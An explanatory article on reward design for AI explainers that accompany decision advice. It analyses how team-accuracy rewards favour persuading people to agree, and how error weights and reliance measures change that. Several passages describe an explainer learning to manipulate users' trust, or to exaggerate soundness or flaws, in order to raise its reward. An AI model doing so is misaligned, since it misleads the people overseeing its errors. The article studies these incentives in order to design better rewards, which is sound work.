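# Rewarding error detection: weighting decision-accuracy rewards toward cases where the AI is wrong

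## Why rewarding team accuracy mostly rewards agreement

In AI-assisted decision-making, an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a hospital's model suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor accepts it or looks further. The person is usually there to catch the AI's mistakes. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, a mostly theoretical paper on how people use such recommendations, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out that this arrangement assumes people can correct the AI's failures, and that people in experiments often cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

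The AI advice is the recommended answer, which often comes with commentary such as an explanation, a critique or a statement of confidence. The explainer is the language model that writes the commentary, whether or not it also produced the advice. The recipient reads the advice and commentary and makes the decision. The recipient is usually a person, but in training a second model sometimes takes that role.

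Developers can train an explainer by rewarding it whenever the recipient decides correctly. But if the AI's advice is right nine times out of ten, then in those cases the explainer earns the reward only if the recipient agrees with the AI.

### What a reward is, and why anyone would reward decisions

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning therefore "can only teach a language model what its reward can recognize", as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a study of training on mathematics problems, puts it.

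Scoring explanations by how much people like them is unreliable, because people don't always prefer the most useful ones. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the decision aid that helped people most also got their worst ratings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly recommends evaluating objective performance and recovery from errors as well as users' confidence and trust.

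Shu and colleagues scored explanations by the decisions people make after reading them. A person sees a case and an explanation, then picks one of two answers, scoring 1 if correct and 0 if not. The value of an explanation is therefore the probability that someone who has read it picks correctly. Asking people about every candidate explanation would be too slow, so the team collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who judged whether short texts came from a human or an AI, and fitted a model to predict people's decisions. The reward was a logarithmic function of the predicted probability of a correct decision. In a later experiment, readers reached an estimated accuracy of 63.7% with explanations from an explainer trained on this reward, compared with 51.0%, about chance, when the explainer had learned from an AI judge's preferences.

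That is a decent argument for rewarding decisions over approval, but it has little bearing on the problem here, because the experiment lacked the conditions that cause it. The explanations offered features to look for but no verdict, so there was no advice to agree with, and exactly half the texts were AI-written. An ordinary adviser does give a verdict, and it is usually right.

### Four possible outcomes

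Once the AI gives advice, each case is either AI-right or AI-wrong, and the recipient either follows the advice or overrides it. An override is any final decision that differs from the advice.

| | Recipient follows the advice | Recipient overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct decision; appropriate reliance | Wrong decision; under-reliance |
| **AI wrong** | Wrong decision; over-reliance | With two options, a correct decision: a correct override, and appropriate reliance. With more options, the decision may still be wrong |

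Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) matches over-reliance and under-reliance to the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance and under-reliance by totals rather than by single cases. A person over-relies by following more of the advice than the AI gets right, and under-relies by following less. In their own example, an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person follows it seven times, which looks perfectly judged by totals. But if those seven include all three of the AI's errors, only four of the ten final decisions are correct. Judged case by case, three of the decisions are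 over-reliant and three are under-reliant. Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this case-by-case sense the traditional view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers. It is the useful sense here because a reward scores one decision at a time.

The value of the bottom-right cell of the table depends on how many options the recipient has. If a loan is either sound or unsound and the AI wrongly calls it sound, a recipient who disagrees is automatically right. If a doctor is choosing among four diagnoses and rejects the AI's wrong one, three remain, and a guess among them will be right a third of the time. When the AI is right, any override is a mistake however many options there are. Extra options therefore make catching an error worth less to the explainer without changing the value of agreement.

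Three quantities now describe the whole arrangement. Let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right, a the share of correct final decisions on AI-right cases, and b the share of correct final decisions on AI-wrong cases. Team accuracy, the share of all final decisions that are correct, is

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Many different pairs of a and b give the same total. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 papers they reviewed reported decision accuracy, and they note that this measure does not directly show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

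### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases with two options each and is right on 900 of them, so p = 0.9. The same advice comes with one of three styles of explanation. Explanation A convinces the recipient to follow the advice every time. With Explanation B, the recipient follows nearly all the right advice and catches half the errors. Explanation C makes the recipient so suspicious that they catch most of the errors but also reject a good deal of right advice.

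| Explanation | a | b | Correct on the 900 AI-right cases | Correct on the 100 AI-wrong cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.50 | 873 | 50 | 923 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 765 | 80 | 845 |

Each percentage point of a adds nine correct decisions, and each percentage point of b adds one. Compared with the explanation under which the recipient catches no errors, B leads to 27 fewer correct decisions when the AI is right and 50 more when it is wrong, a net gain of 23. C leads to 135 fewer and 80 more, a net loss of 55. C therefore ranks last on team accuracy, even though the recipient catches the most errors under it.

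C's recipient overrides the advice 215 times when there are only 100 errors to find. Even if those overrides covered every error, the recipient would make 885 correct decisions, fewer than the AI makes alone. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-option tasks, anyone who follows less than a share 2p − 1 of the advice must finish below the AI's own accuracy, p. Here the threshold is 80%, and C's recipient follows 78.5%.

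Team accuracy does reward error detection, since B beats A and an explainer that enabled perfect discernment would score 1,000. But it gives little reward for detection compared with agreement. A recipient who cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows 80% of it gets 740 cases right. An explainer that gets this recipient to follow all of the advice adds 160 correct decisions without using any information about the cases. An explainer that exposes all 100 errors, and leaves the recipient's handling of right advice unchanged, adds only 80 and has to identify exactly which cases the AI got wrong.

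The first of those gains is an example of a result in the same paper. When people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy rises linearly with how often they follow the AI, provided it is right more than half the time. The slope is 2p − 1, so at p = 0.9, following the AI ten percentage points more often raises expected accuracy by eight points. The problem grows as the AI becomes more accurate. At p = 0.99, a one-point increase in a raises accuracy 99 times as much as a one-point increase in b, and perfect error detection beats total agreement by only ten decisions in a thousand.

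An explainer with no idea which cases the AI got wrong gets an average reward of 0.9 per case if it persuades the recipient to agree and 0.1 if it persuades them to disagree, so training pushes it towards urging agreement everywhere. An explainer that has some idea can do better, and in principle enough training would teach it to, because perfect discernment still gets the highest score. In practice, the explainer will learn persuasion instead if it finds that easier than detecting errors. Only one training case in ten rewards exposing an error, and where the explainer is the same model that gave the advice, it presumably failed to recognise the error in the first place.

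A good record, such as being right nine times in ten, may also make an AI more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made language-model advisers more persuasive but did not do so for human advisers.

### The same pattern in people

Changing how AI advice is displayed can raise team accuracy by increasing agreement, even when no explainer is trained for accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with AI advice that was right on 75% of trials. The plainest display showed only the overall advice. The fullest added separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest because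 participants followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), even though they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

Per thousand decisions, that is about 72 more correct decisions when the AI was right and 21 fewer when it was wrong. The fullest display would have earned the highest team-accuracy reward of the four, although its viewers caught the fewest AI errors. The evidence for the loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Across all four displays, the researchers could not detect a difference in how people handled wrong advice (p = .218). Their narrower comparison of displays with and without the separate assessments did find fewer correct overrides with the assessments (p = .040).

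The two effects can also cancel, so that the total doesn't change. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results in which over-reliance grew while accuracy stayed about the same, at 65.9%, 65.5% and 66.9% in the three conditions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found something similar with explanations from language models. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right. Adding explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more, without a meaningful gain in average accuracy.

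However, people should often agree with the AI more than they do. In the quiz teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), players missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, while wrong AI answers misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they were initially right. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Every group scored below the 75% it would have reached by always following the AI. If the only goal is more correct decisions on cases like these, an explainer that persuades people to agree with the AI serves it fairly well.

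Someone who always follows the AI adds nothing to its accuracy. The reason to pay a loan officer or a doctor to review its recommendations is to catch the minority that are wrong. Those errors may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, but team accuracy counts every decision the same.

Researchers have proposed three kinds of remedy. Reweighting gives a larger reward for a correct decision when the AI is wrong than when it is right, and a large enough weight would put Explanation C ahead of the other two. Scoring overrides specifically rewards rejecting wrong advice and getting the answer right. Reliance measures replace accuracy with a measure of whether people followed and overrode the AI in the right places, but some of them are in effect decision accuracy. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as the chance that a person matches the AI's correct predictions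 and departs from its incorrect ones, and notes that this is in effect decision accuracy. Mishra and colleagues say the same of their own measure for two-option tasks. Rewarding an explainer on such a measure would leave the nine-to-one trade-off unchanged. To change the incentive, a measure has to keep a and b separate, or combine them in a ratio other than p to 1 − p.

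## What an error weight does to the reward, in theory

An error weight w makes a correct decision on an AI-wrong case worth w times as much as a correct decision on an AI-right case. The reward becomes

weighted reward = p·a + w(1 − p)·b.

With w = 1, the reward is team accuracy. For any w, the reward's highest possible value is p + w(1 − p), and dividing by it gives a percentage that is comparable across weights. At p = 0.9, a weight of 9 makes the 100 cases in a thousand where the AI is wrong count as much as the 900 where it is right, and the percentage becomes the average of a and b, the balanced score. The table re-scores the three explanations from the thousand-case example and adds a recipient who always overrides the AI.

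| | a | b | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Explanation B | 0.97 | 0.50 | 92.3% | 85.3% | 73.5% |
| Explanation C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 84.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Always override | 0.00 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

C overtakes A once w exceeds about 1.7 and overtakes B at 3.6, so which explanation counts as best depends on the choice of w.

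### The weight at which blanket agreement stops paying

In a two-option task, a is simply the follow rate on AI-right cases. If g is the follow rate on AI-wrong cases, then b = 1 − g and

weighted reward = p·a + w(1 − p)·(1 − g).

Now set w = p/(1 − p). The factor w(1 − p) becomes p, so

weighted reward = p·(1 + a − g),

and dividing by the maximum, 2p, gives

balanced score = ½ + ½·(a − g).

The reward then depends only on the gap between how often recipients follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. That gap is zero for a recipient who always follows, one who always overrides, and one who follows a random 80% of the advice, so all three score 50%. An explainer gets no extra reward for making people equally more willing to accept right and wrong advice.

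If people become more likely to follow the AI by the same amount d whether it is right or wrong, the reward changes by d·[p − w(1 − p)], where p is the AI's accuracy and w is the error weight. At p = 0.9, a rise of ten percentage points changes the reward per case by +0.08 at w = 1, +0.06 at w = 3, 0 at w = 9 and −0.11 at w = 20. The reward therefore encourages persuading people to follow the AI in general when w is below p/(1 − p), and making them doubt it in general when w is above that.

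In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. Visible agreement therefore carried no information about correctness, but it made participants more likely to follow the advice. The neutral weight at p = 0.75 is 3. On the balanced score, the gain in team accuracy from the plainest display to the fullest shrinks from 5.1 points to 0.6 (55.8% to 56.4%).

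This neutrality holds only for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and for shifts that move both follow rates equally. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, describes recipients who can tell to some degree. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to separate sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes signal from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before acting. Suppose a recipient has a noisy impression of how sound each piece of advice is, with bell-shaped distributions for right and wrong advice whose centres lie one standard deviation apart. With a lenient criterion, they might follow 93% of the right advice and 69% of the wrong advice. If an explainer only makes them more suspicious, moving the criterion to the midpoint between the two centres, they follow 69% and 31%. The balanced score rises from 62% to 69%,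 although the recipient is no better at telling good advice from bad, and team accuracy at p = 0.9 falls from 87% to 69%. So an explainer can still earn a balanced reward by manipulating people's general level of trust, provided it moves their criterion towards the midpoint.

The neutral weight also depends on p, which a developer has to estimate. A weight of 9 rewards doubt if the AI turns out to be right 80% of the time, where the neutral weight is 4, and persuasion if the AI is right 95% of the time, where the neutral weight is 19. Even within a single set of cases, if the AI gets 99% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones right, a uniform weight of 9 rewards urging agreement on the easy cases and disagreement on the hard ones. That has some use, since errors are more common in the hard cases, but an explainer could do it without locating any errors.

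When there are more than two options and only a share k of the overrides on AI-wrong cases are correct, the neutral weight is p/[k(1 − p)]. For the doctor who guesses among three remaining diagnoses, k is one third, so the neutral weight at p = 0.9 is 27. A weight of 9 would still reward agreement more than overriding.

### When the recipient should override

The weight also implies a rule for the recipient. Suppose that after reading the advice and the explanation, the recipient thinks the AI is right with probability q. In a two-option task, following earns q on average and overriding earns w(1 − q). Following is the better choice only when

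q/(1 − q) > w,

that is, when the odds that the AI is right exceed the error weight.

Engineers have a standard version of this rule for classifiers, the programs that sort cases into categories, when one kind of mistake costs more than another. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states it, following a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan: label a case positive when its probability exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. If "follow the advice" is the positive label, following wrong advice is a false positive that costs w, and rejecting right advice is a false negative that costs 1. The threshold is w/(w + 1), which is 50% at w = 1, 75% at w = 3 and 90% at w = 9. (The rule ignores the effort of working out an answer. As *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows, effort gives a rational person reason to accept advice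 even when they would do better alone.)

The rule shows how people should decide under the balanced score. Before the recipient reads the explanation, the odds that the AI is right are p/(1 − p), or 9 to 1 in the running example. The explanation multiplies those odds by the ratio of how often such an explanation appears when the AI is right to how often it appears when the AI is wrong. When w equals the starting odds, as it does in the balanced score, w and the starting odds cancel. The recipient should then follow the AI whenever the ratio is above 1, however often the AI is right overall.

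An explainer that sometimes warns of a possible flaw in the advice may add nothing to team accuracy, even if the warning is six times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong. Over 1,000 cases at p = 0.9, suppose the warning appears on 60% of the AI-wrong cases (60 cases) and 10% of the AI-right cases (90 cases). The AI is still right on 90 of the 150 cases with a warning, or 60%, so a recipient who wants the most correct decisions should follow the advice even after a warning. Team accuracy then stays at 90%, and the explainer gets no reward for the warning. If the recipient overrides the advice on every warning, they gain 60 correct decisions and lose 90, and team accuracy drops to 87%.

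After a warning, the odds that the AI is right are 90 to 60, or 1.5, so any error weight above 1.5 makes overriding worthwhile and rewards the warning. On the balanced score, a recipient who overrides on warnings has a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 and scores 75%, while one who ignores them scores 50%.

Raw accuracy does reward better warnings. If the warning appears on only 5% of AI-right cases, it flags 45 of them alongside the 60 errors. The AI is then right less than half the time after a warning, and overriding it gives 915 correct decisions out of 1,000. Overriding breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. At p = 0.99, the break-even rate is about 0.6% for a warning that catches the same share of errors, so the better the AI, the lower a detector's false-alarm rate has to be before team accuracy rewards it.

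The example assumes that the recipient knows nothing beyond the warning, but a person who can look at the case again may get more out of it. If a reviewer studies the 150 flagged cases and decides 80% of them correctly, that gives 120 correct decisions instead of the 90 from following the AI, and the total rises to 930. A warning that is wrong more often than it is right can therefore be worth having if people use it to decide where to look, and even unweighted accuracy then rewards it.

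Another difficulty is that the weight changes the explainer's reward but not the recipient's aims. Suppose the developer rewards the explainer at w = 9 and the recipient wants to be right as often as possible. The recipient would still follow the advice after an honest warning that "advice like this is right 60% of the time", so the explainer would earn no extra reward. A warning that sounded more certain than the evidence allows would lead the recipient to override the advice, and the explainer would earn more. Weighting only the explainer's reward therefore encourages it to exaggerate flaws, much as the unweighted reward encourages it to exaggerate soundness.

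### The defence of raw accuracy

If every mistake is equally harmful, team accuracy is the right target. Overriding the AI on the 10% false-alarm warning produces 30 more wrong decisions per thousand, even though the team catches 60 of the AI's errors, so the people affected are worse off overall.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give this defence some empirical support. They used ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, to compare ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which one person and the AI decide separately. If the two disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining decisions that people had made without AI help. It beat ordinary advice on every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

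The gain came from accepting more of the AI's answers, which were right in 77% of cases. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people who received its answer as advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Compared with ordinary advice, the independent procedure did 10.4 points better on cases where the AI was right and 11.9 points worse on cases where it was wrong. The balanced score is a plain average over the two kinds of case, so the independent procedure scores about 0.7 points lower on it, even though its raw accuracy is clearly higher.

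A person's own disagreement with the AI is a natural counterpart to the flaw warning. In the same figures, the AI disagreed with the person and was right on 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong on 13%. When the two disagree, then, the odds that the AI is right are about 1.6 to 1. The person should usually accept the AI's answer if all errors are equally bad, but usually keep their own if following a wrong answer is more than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The data can't settle which is correct, because that depends on how bad each error is.

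In practice, one kind of error is often worse than the other. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pneumonia on a chest X-ray, where a false alarm inconveniences the patient and a missed case may be fatal. But this is a weaker argument for an error weight than it first appears, because the harm depends on whether the disease was missed or falsely detected, not on who made the mistake. Suppose a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. When the AI's advice is "no pneumonia", following wrong advice is 99 times as bad as rejecting right advice, so the proper weight is 99. When the advice is "pneumonia", following wrong advice is the false alarm and rejecting right advice is the missed case, so the proper weight is 1/99. A single weight of 9 on all AI-wrong cases would be far too low for the first kind of advice and far too high for the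 second.

An error weight fits the costs better when the fallback after an override is quick and easy. If overriding a payment approval means that a colleague checks it, rejecting right advice takes a few minutes of the colleague's time, while following wrong advice loses the money. Even then, there is no reason to expect the cost ratio to equal p/(1 − p). If the AI is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and the cost ratio is 3, following the AI minimises expected cost whenever it is more than 75% likely to be right, but maximises the expected balanced score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

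The other reply to the defence is that a reward can be right as a measure of the finished system and still be poor for training a model to get there. Under team accuracy, the warning with a 10% false-alarm rate scores lower than silence if people act on it, and the same if they ignore it. An explainer would have to get its false-alarm rate below 6.7% before the reward favoured warning, and training that starts above that rate will tend to teach it to say nothing. At w = 9, the warning with 10% false alarms already scores higher than silence, and each reduction in false alarms raises the reward further. A developer might therefore train with a weight that nobody would use to judge the deployed system.

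### Why weighting the training can backfire

Autor and colleagues tested putting the costs into training and found that it did worse than adding them afterwards. They studied classifiers that learn from labelled images, with no explanations and no human recipients, but their study is still the most direct evidence on how a large weight affects learning.

They trained neural networks on about 91,000 chest X-rays and on two standard sets of everyday images. Training minimised a loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. In one arm, mistakes on a chosen category, such as pneumonia, counted 99 times as much as mistakes on any other. In the other arm, they trained with an unweighted loss and then applied the weights to the finished model's probabilities. With only two categories, a pneumonia probability of q becomes 99q/(99q + 1 − q). They then scored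 both arms on the weighted loss, which only the first had trained on, and repeated each experiment five times.

For pneumonia, the average weighted loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with weights added afterwards, about 7% lower. The worst of the five adjusted runs (0.755) beat the best of the five weighted ones (0.796). Adjusting afterwards also gave a lower average loss in every other comparison, by between 1.4% for a common lung finding and 27% for pictures of cats. The loss was 3.7% lower in the comparison where the weights made rare and common categories count equally, which is the classifier's equivalent of the balanced score. The actual classifications improved less, and for two of the X-ray findings they did not improve on average.

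A classifier has to learn how probable each category is and then choose what to output. A heavy weight on missed pneumonia corrects the choice by making the model report pneumonia more readily. But the weight also reduces the reward for learning. Take three patients whose true probabilities of pneumonia are 10%, 50% and 90%. Without a weight, the best outputs are those same probabilities. Under a 99-to-1 weight, they are about 92%, 99% and 99.9%. Telling the patients apart then hardly reduces the model's loss, so training does little to teach it the difference. In the limit where only one category counts, the model can minimise its loss by always outputting that category, without learning anything about the patients. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't help, because engineers would reduce the training step size to compensate.

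Weighted training did beat unweighted training when nobody adjusted the unweighted model's outputs, so ignoring the costs was the worst of the three options. The paper also notes that weighting could help where the early stages of learning are very easy, since its incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities. Three of the same researchers had earlier found only small effects for a two-category version of the pneumonia task. Whether the AI's advice is right or wrong is also a two-category question, so the damage from weighting an explainer's reward may be modest.

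A bigger gap in the comparison with explainers is that the unweighted loss in these experiments rewards every improvement in a probability, and team accuracy doesn't. Consider the usual logarithmic loss for the flaw warning with the 10% false-alarm rate. A model that always gives the AI a 90% chance of being right has an average loss of 0.325. A model that gives 60% after a warning and 95% otherwise has a loss of 0.262, about a fifth lower. The logarithmic score therefore rewards using that warning even at equal weights, while team accuracy doesn't. The lesson that carries over is probably to train on a score that rewards good probabilities and then apply the costs, which gives no support to training on raw accuracy. For an explainer, that would mean training it to give the probability that the advice is right and letting the hospital or bank choose the level below which staff must look again.

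### Applying the weight after training

That plan relies on people responding sensibly to a stated probability, and often they don't. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that the way a system presents its advice, such as the confidence it displays, shifts people's decisions. Its method learns those shifts first and brings in the costs later.

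The method first trains a model that predicts, for each case and each possible way of handling it, the probability of four outcomes, defined by whether the final decision agrees with the AI and whether the AI is right. The ways of handling a case include letting the AI decide alone and showing a person the AI's advice with its confidence raised or lowered. The method then assigns a penalty to each outcome and picks the option with the lowest expected penalty for each case. Changing the penalties requires no retraining.

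An error weight fits directly into the second step. Explanation B leads people to reject right advice in 2.7% of all cases and follow wrong advice in 5%. For Explanation C, the figures are 13.5% and 2%. If following wrong advice counts w times as much as rejecting right advice, the expected loss per hundred cases at w = 1 is 7.7 for B and 15.5 for C, so the system would show B. At w = 9 the losses are 47.7 and 31.5, so it would show C. Both settings use the same predictions, so a hospital that changed its view of how serious each error is could change the weight immediately.

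The mathematical guarantee covers any bounded scoring of the four outcomes, including error weights, but Gao and colleagues did not test any error weights. They varied only the penalty for consulting a person, and in the classification tests that used the four outcomes, they penalized following wrong advice and rejecting right advice equally. In a sarcasm-detection task with simulated human responses, their neural-network version reached 80.6% accuracy with no consultation penalty, against 79.2% for the best single fixed policy, and it consulted people less as the penalty rose. On chest X-rays, using the recorded judgements of 159 radiologists, it beat the best fixed policy when the penalty was low and sent every case to the AI once the penalty was high. In a house-price task, the advantage disappeared on one of the three random splits of the data.

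Even if the weights worked as the theory predicts, the method could only choose from a fixed set of displays for which data already exist. It can decide when to show Explanation C but cannot write it, and a language model learning to write explanations needs a reward during training.

### Multiplying, oversampling or taking the worse group

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) groups methods for incorporating costs into a classifier by whether they change the training set, the training loss, or the outputs after training. When training an explainer, the options are to multiply the reward on AI-wrong cases by w, show the explainer more AI-wrong cases, or score AI-right and AI-wrong cases separately and use the lower score.

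Multiplying the reward by an error weight keeps the natural mix of cases and is the simplest method to implement. But it makes learning depend on a few large rewards, and some reinforcement-learning algorithms rescale the rewards within each case, which cancels a weight applied to the whole case.

Oversampling draws AI-wrong cases more often and gives a reward of 1 for every correct decision. If half the training cases are AI-wrong, the average reward equals the balanced score, so in theory the incentive is the same. Autor and colleagues point out that drawing the same examples repeatedly is redundant and that leaving others out wastes data. When the recipients are human, seeing the AI fail half the time may also lead them to treat its advice differently than if they saw it fail one time in ten.

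Taking the lower of a and b as the score requires no estimate of p, and it gives nothing to an explainer that does well on one group by failing entirely on the other. Explanations A, B and C score 0%, 50% and 80%. But this score is far from neutral, because it behaves as if w were infinite while b is lower than a. A recipient who switches from always following the AI to tossing a coin raises the score from 0% to 50% without learning anything. With the flaw warning, a recipient who overrides the AI whenever there is a warning gets a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, for a score of 60%. The recipient can raise it to 69% by also overriding a random 23% of the cases without a warning, but the AI is right on 95% of those cases, so team accuracy falls from 87% to 69%.

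All of these put more emphasis on the smaller group of cases, and that has a price in noise. A common rule of thumb for how much information a weighted sample carries is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. For 900 cases at weight 1 and 100 cases at weight 9,

(900 × 1 + 100 × 9)² / (900 × 1² + 100 × 9²) = 1,800² / 9,000 = 360.

A thousand cases then carry about as much statistical information as 360 equally weighted ones. At the neutral weight the fraction is always 4p(1 − p), so at p = 0.99 a thousand cases carry about as much information as 40. Repeating the same 100 errors nine times adds no information. Recovering the loss takes new cases where the AI is wrong, and at a 10% error rate a developer has to check about 5,000 answers to find 500 of them.

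## Measures that score reliance instead of raw accuracy

An error weight changes how much a correct decision earns. A reliance measure instead scores whether the advice changed the decision and whether the change improved it. If a doctor would have spotted a tumour without help and the AI spots it too, the diagnosis is right, but not because of the advice. In *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) proposed excluding such cases and measuring only those in which the advice contradicts the person's own opinion.

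### Answering before and after the advice

Researchers can find those cases only if they know what the person would have decided alone. So the person answers without help, then sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and answers again. The procedure comes from psychological research on how people take advice from one another. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it or a version with more steps.

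The invented counts below cover 1,000 cases with two options each. The AI is right on 900 of them, and the person is right on 750 before seeing the advice.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 125 | 75 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer:

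relative AI reliance = 125 / 200 = 62.5%.

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer:

relative self-reliance = 35 / 50 = 70%.

A person who always knew whom to believe would score 100% on both.

The first answer also helps show where a mistake came from. The person in the table shares 65 of the AI's 100 errors, but had already made 50 of them alone. In only 15 cases did they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. The measure b, the share of correct final decisions on cases where the AI is wrong, is 35% here and counts all 65 errors the same way.

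Neither reliance measure includes the 750 cases in which the first answer matches the advice. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons an answer that the AI also gave, they have relied on neither. When the new answer is correct, Schemmer's team regards the result as collaboration and leaves it out. That exclusion causes problems when the measures are used as rewards.

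### An experiment with hotel reviews

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used the two measures to test whether explanations help. They analysed the decisions of 199 people recruited online, who each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. For 99 of them, the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted. Participants earned a flat fee plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

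The AI was 86% accurate on reviews of this kind, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them. Each participant therefore saw eight wrong verdicts, compared with about two in a random sample.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
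| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in relative self-reliance was not significant (p = 0.54). Seeing the AI's verdict lowered accuracy by 1.6 points without highlighting but raised it by about 2.5 points with highlighting, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

The verdict-only group's 72% self-reliance may mostly reflect a reluctance to change any answer. People in this group kept 71.9% of their right answers against wrong advice, so they gave in to it 28.1% of the time. They gave in to right advice at almost the same rate, 29.6%, which suggests they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. The researchers instead took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

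With highlighting, people gave in to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time. The gap between the two rates grew from about 1.5 points to about 8, which would mean people got better at telling right advice from wrong, but the growth could easily be chance. Each of the four rates has a standard error of about three points, so the growth in the gap has a standard error of about six if the errors are independent.

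Participants who reported more trust in the AI had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for teams that are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, and neither group met that standard. The standard is hard to meet when the AI is highly accurate. In the invented table, the person decides correctly despite wrong advice 35 times but rejects right advice 75 times, so the team gets 860 cases right against the AI's 900. With relative self-reliance at 70%, relative AI reliance would have to exceed 82.5% for the team to beat the AI.

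### The simpler measures, and how often researchers use them

Raees and Papangelis counted how many of their 22 papers reported each measure. The table applies the measures to the invented example.

| Measure | What it is | In the example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | Share of wrong advice that the person follows | 65% | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Share of wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 62.5% | 10 |
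| Relative self-reliance | Share of right first answers kept after wrong advice | 70% | 9 |
| Under-reliance rate | Share of right advice that the person rejects | 8% | 8 |
| Agreement rate | Share of final answers that match the advice | 89% | 8 |
| Switch rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice | 56% | 8 |
| Accuracy on initial disagreements | Share of initial disagreements that end in a right answer | 64% | 5 |

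These counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the reviewers searched 729 results and included only papers that measured appropriate reliance. They excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

The same name can also refer to different calculations. The over-reliance rate in the table is 65% because the person followed 65 of the 100 wrong pieces of advice. Another version counts only the cases in which the advice overturned a right answer, which happened in 15 of the 50 cases where it could have, or 30%. The formula in the review's appendix divides those 15 cases by all 250 initial disagreements, which gives 6%. Anyone comparing over-reliance across papers has to check the denominators.

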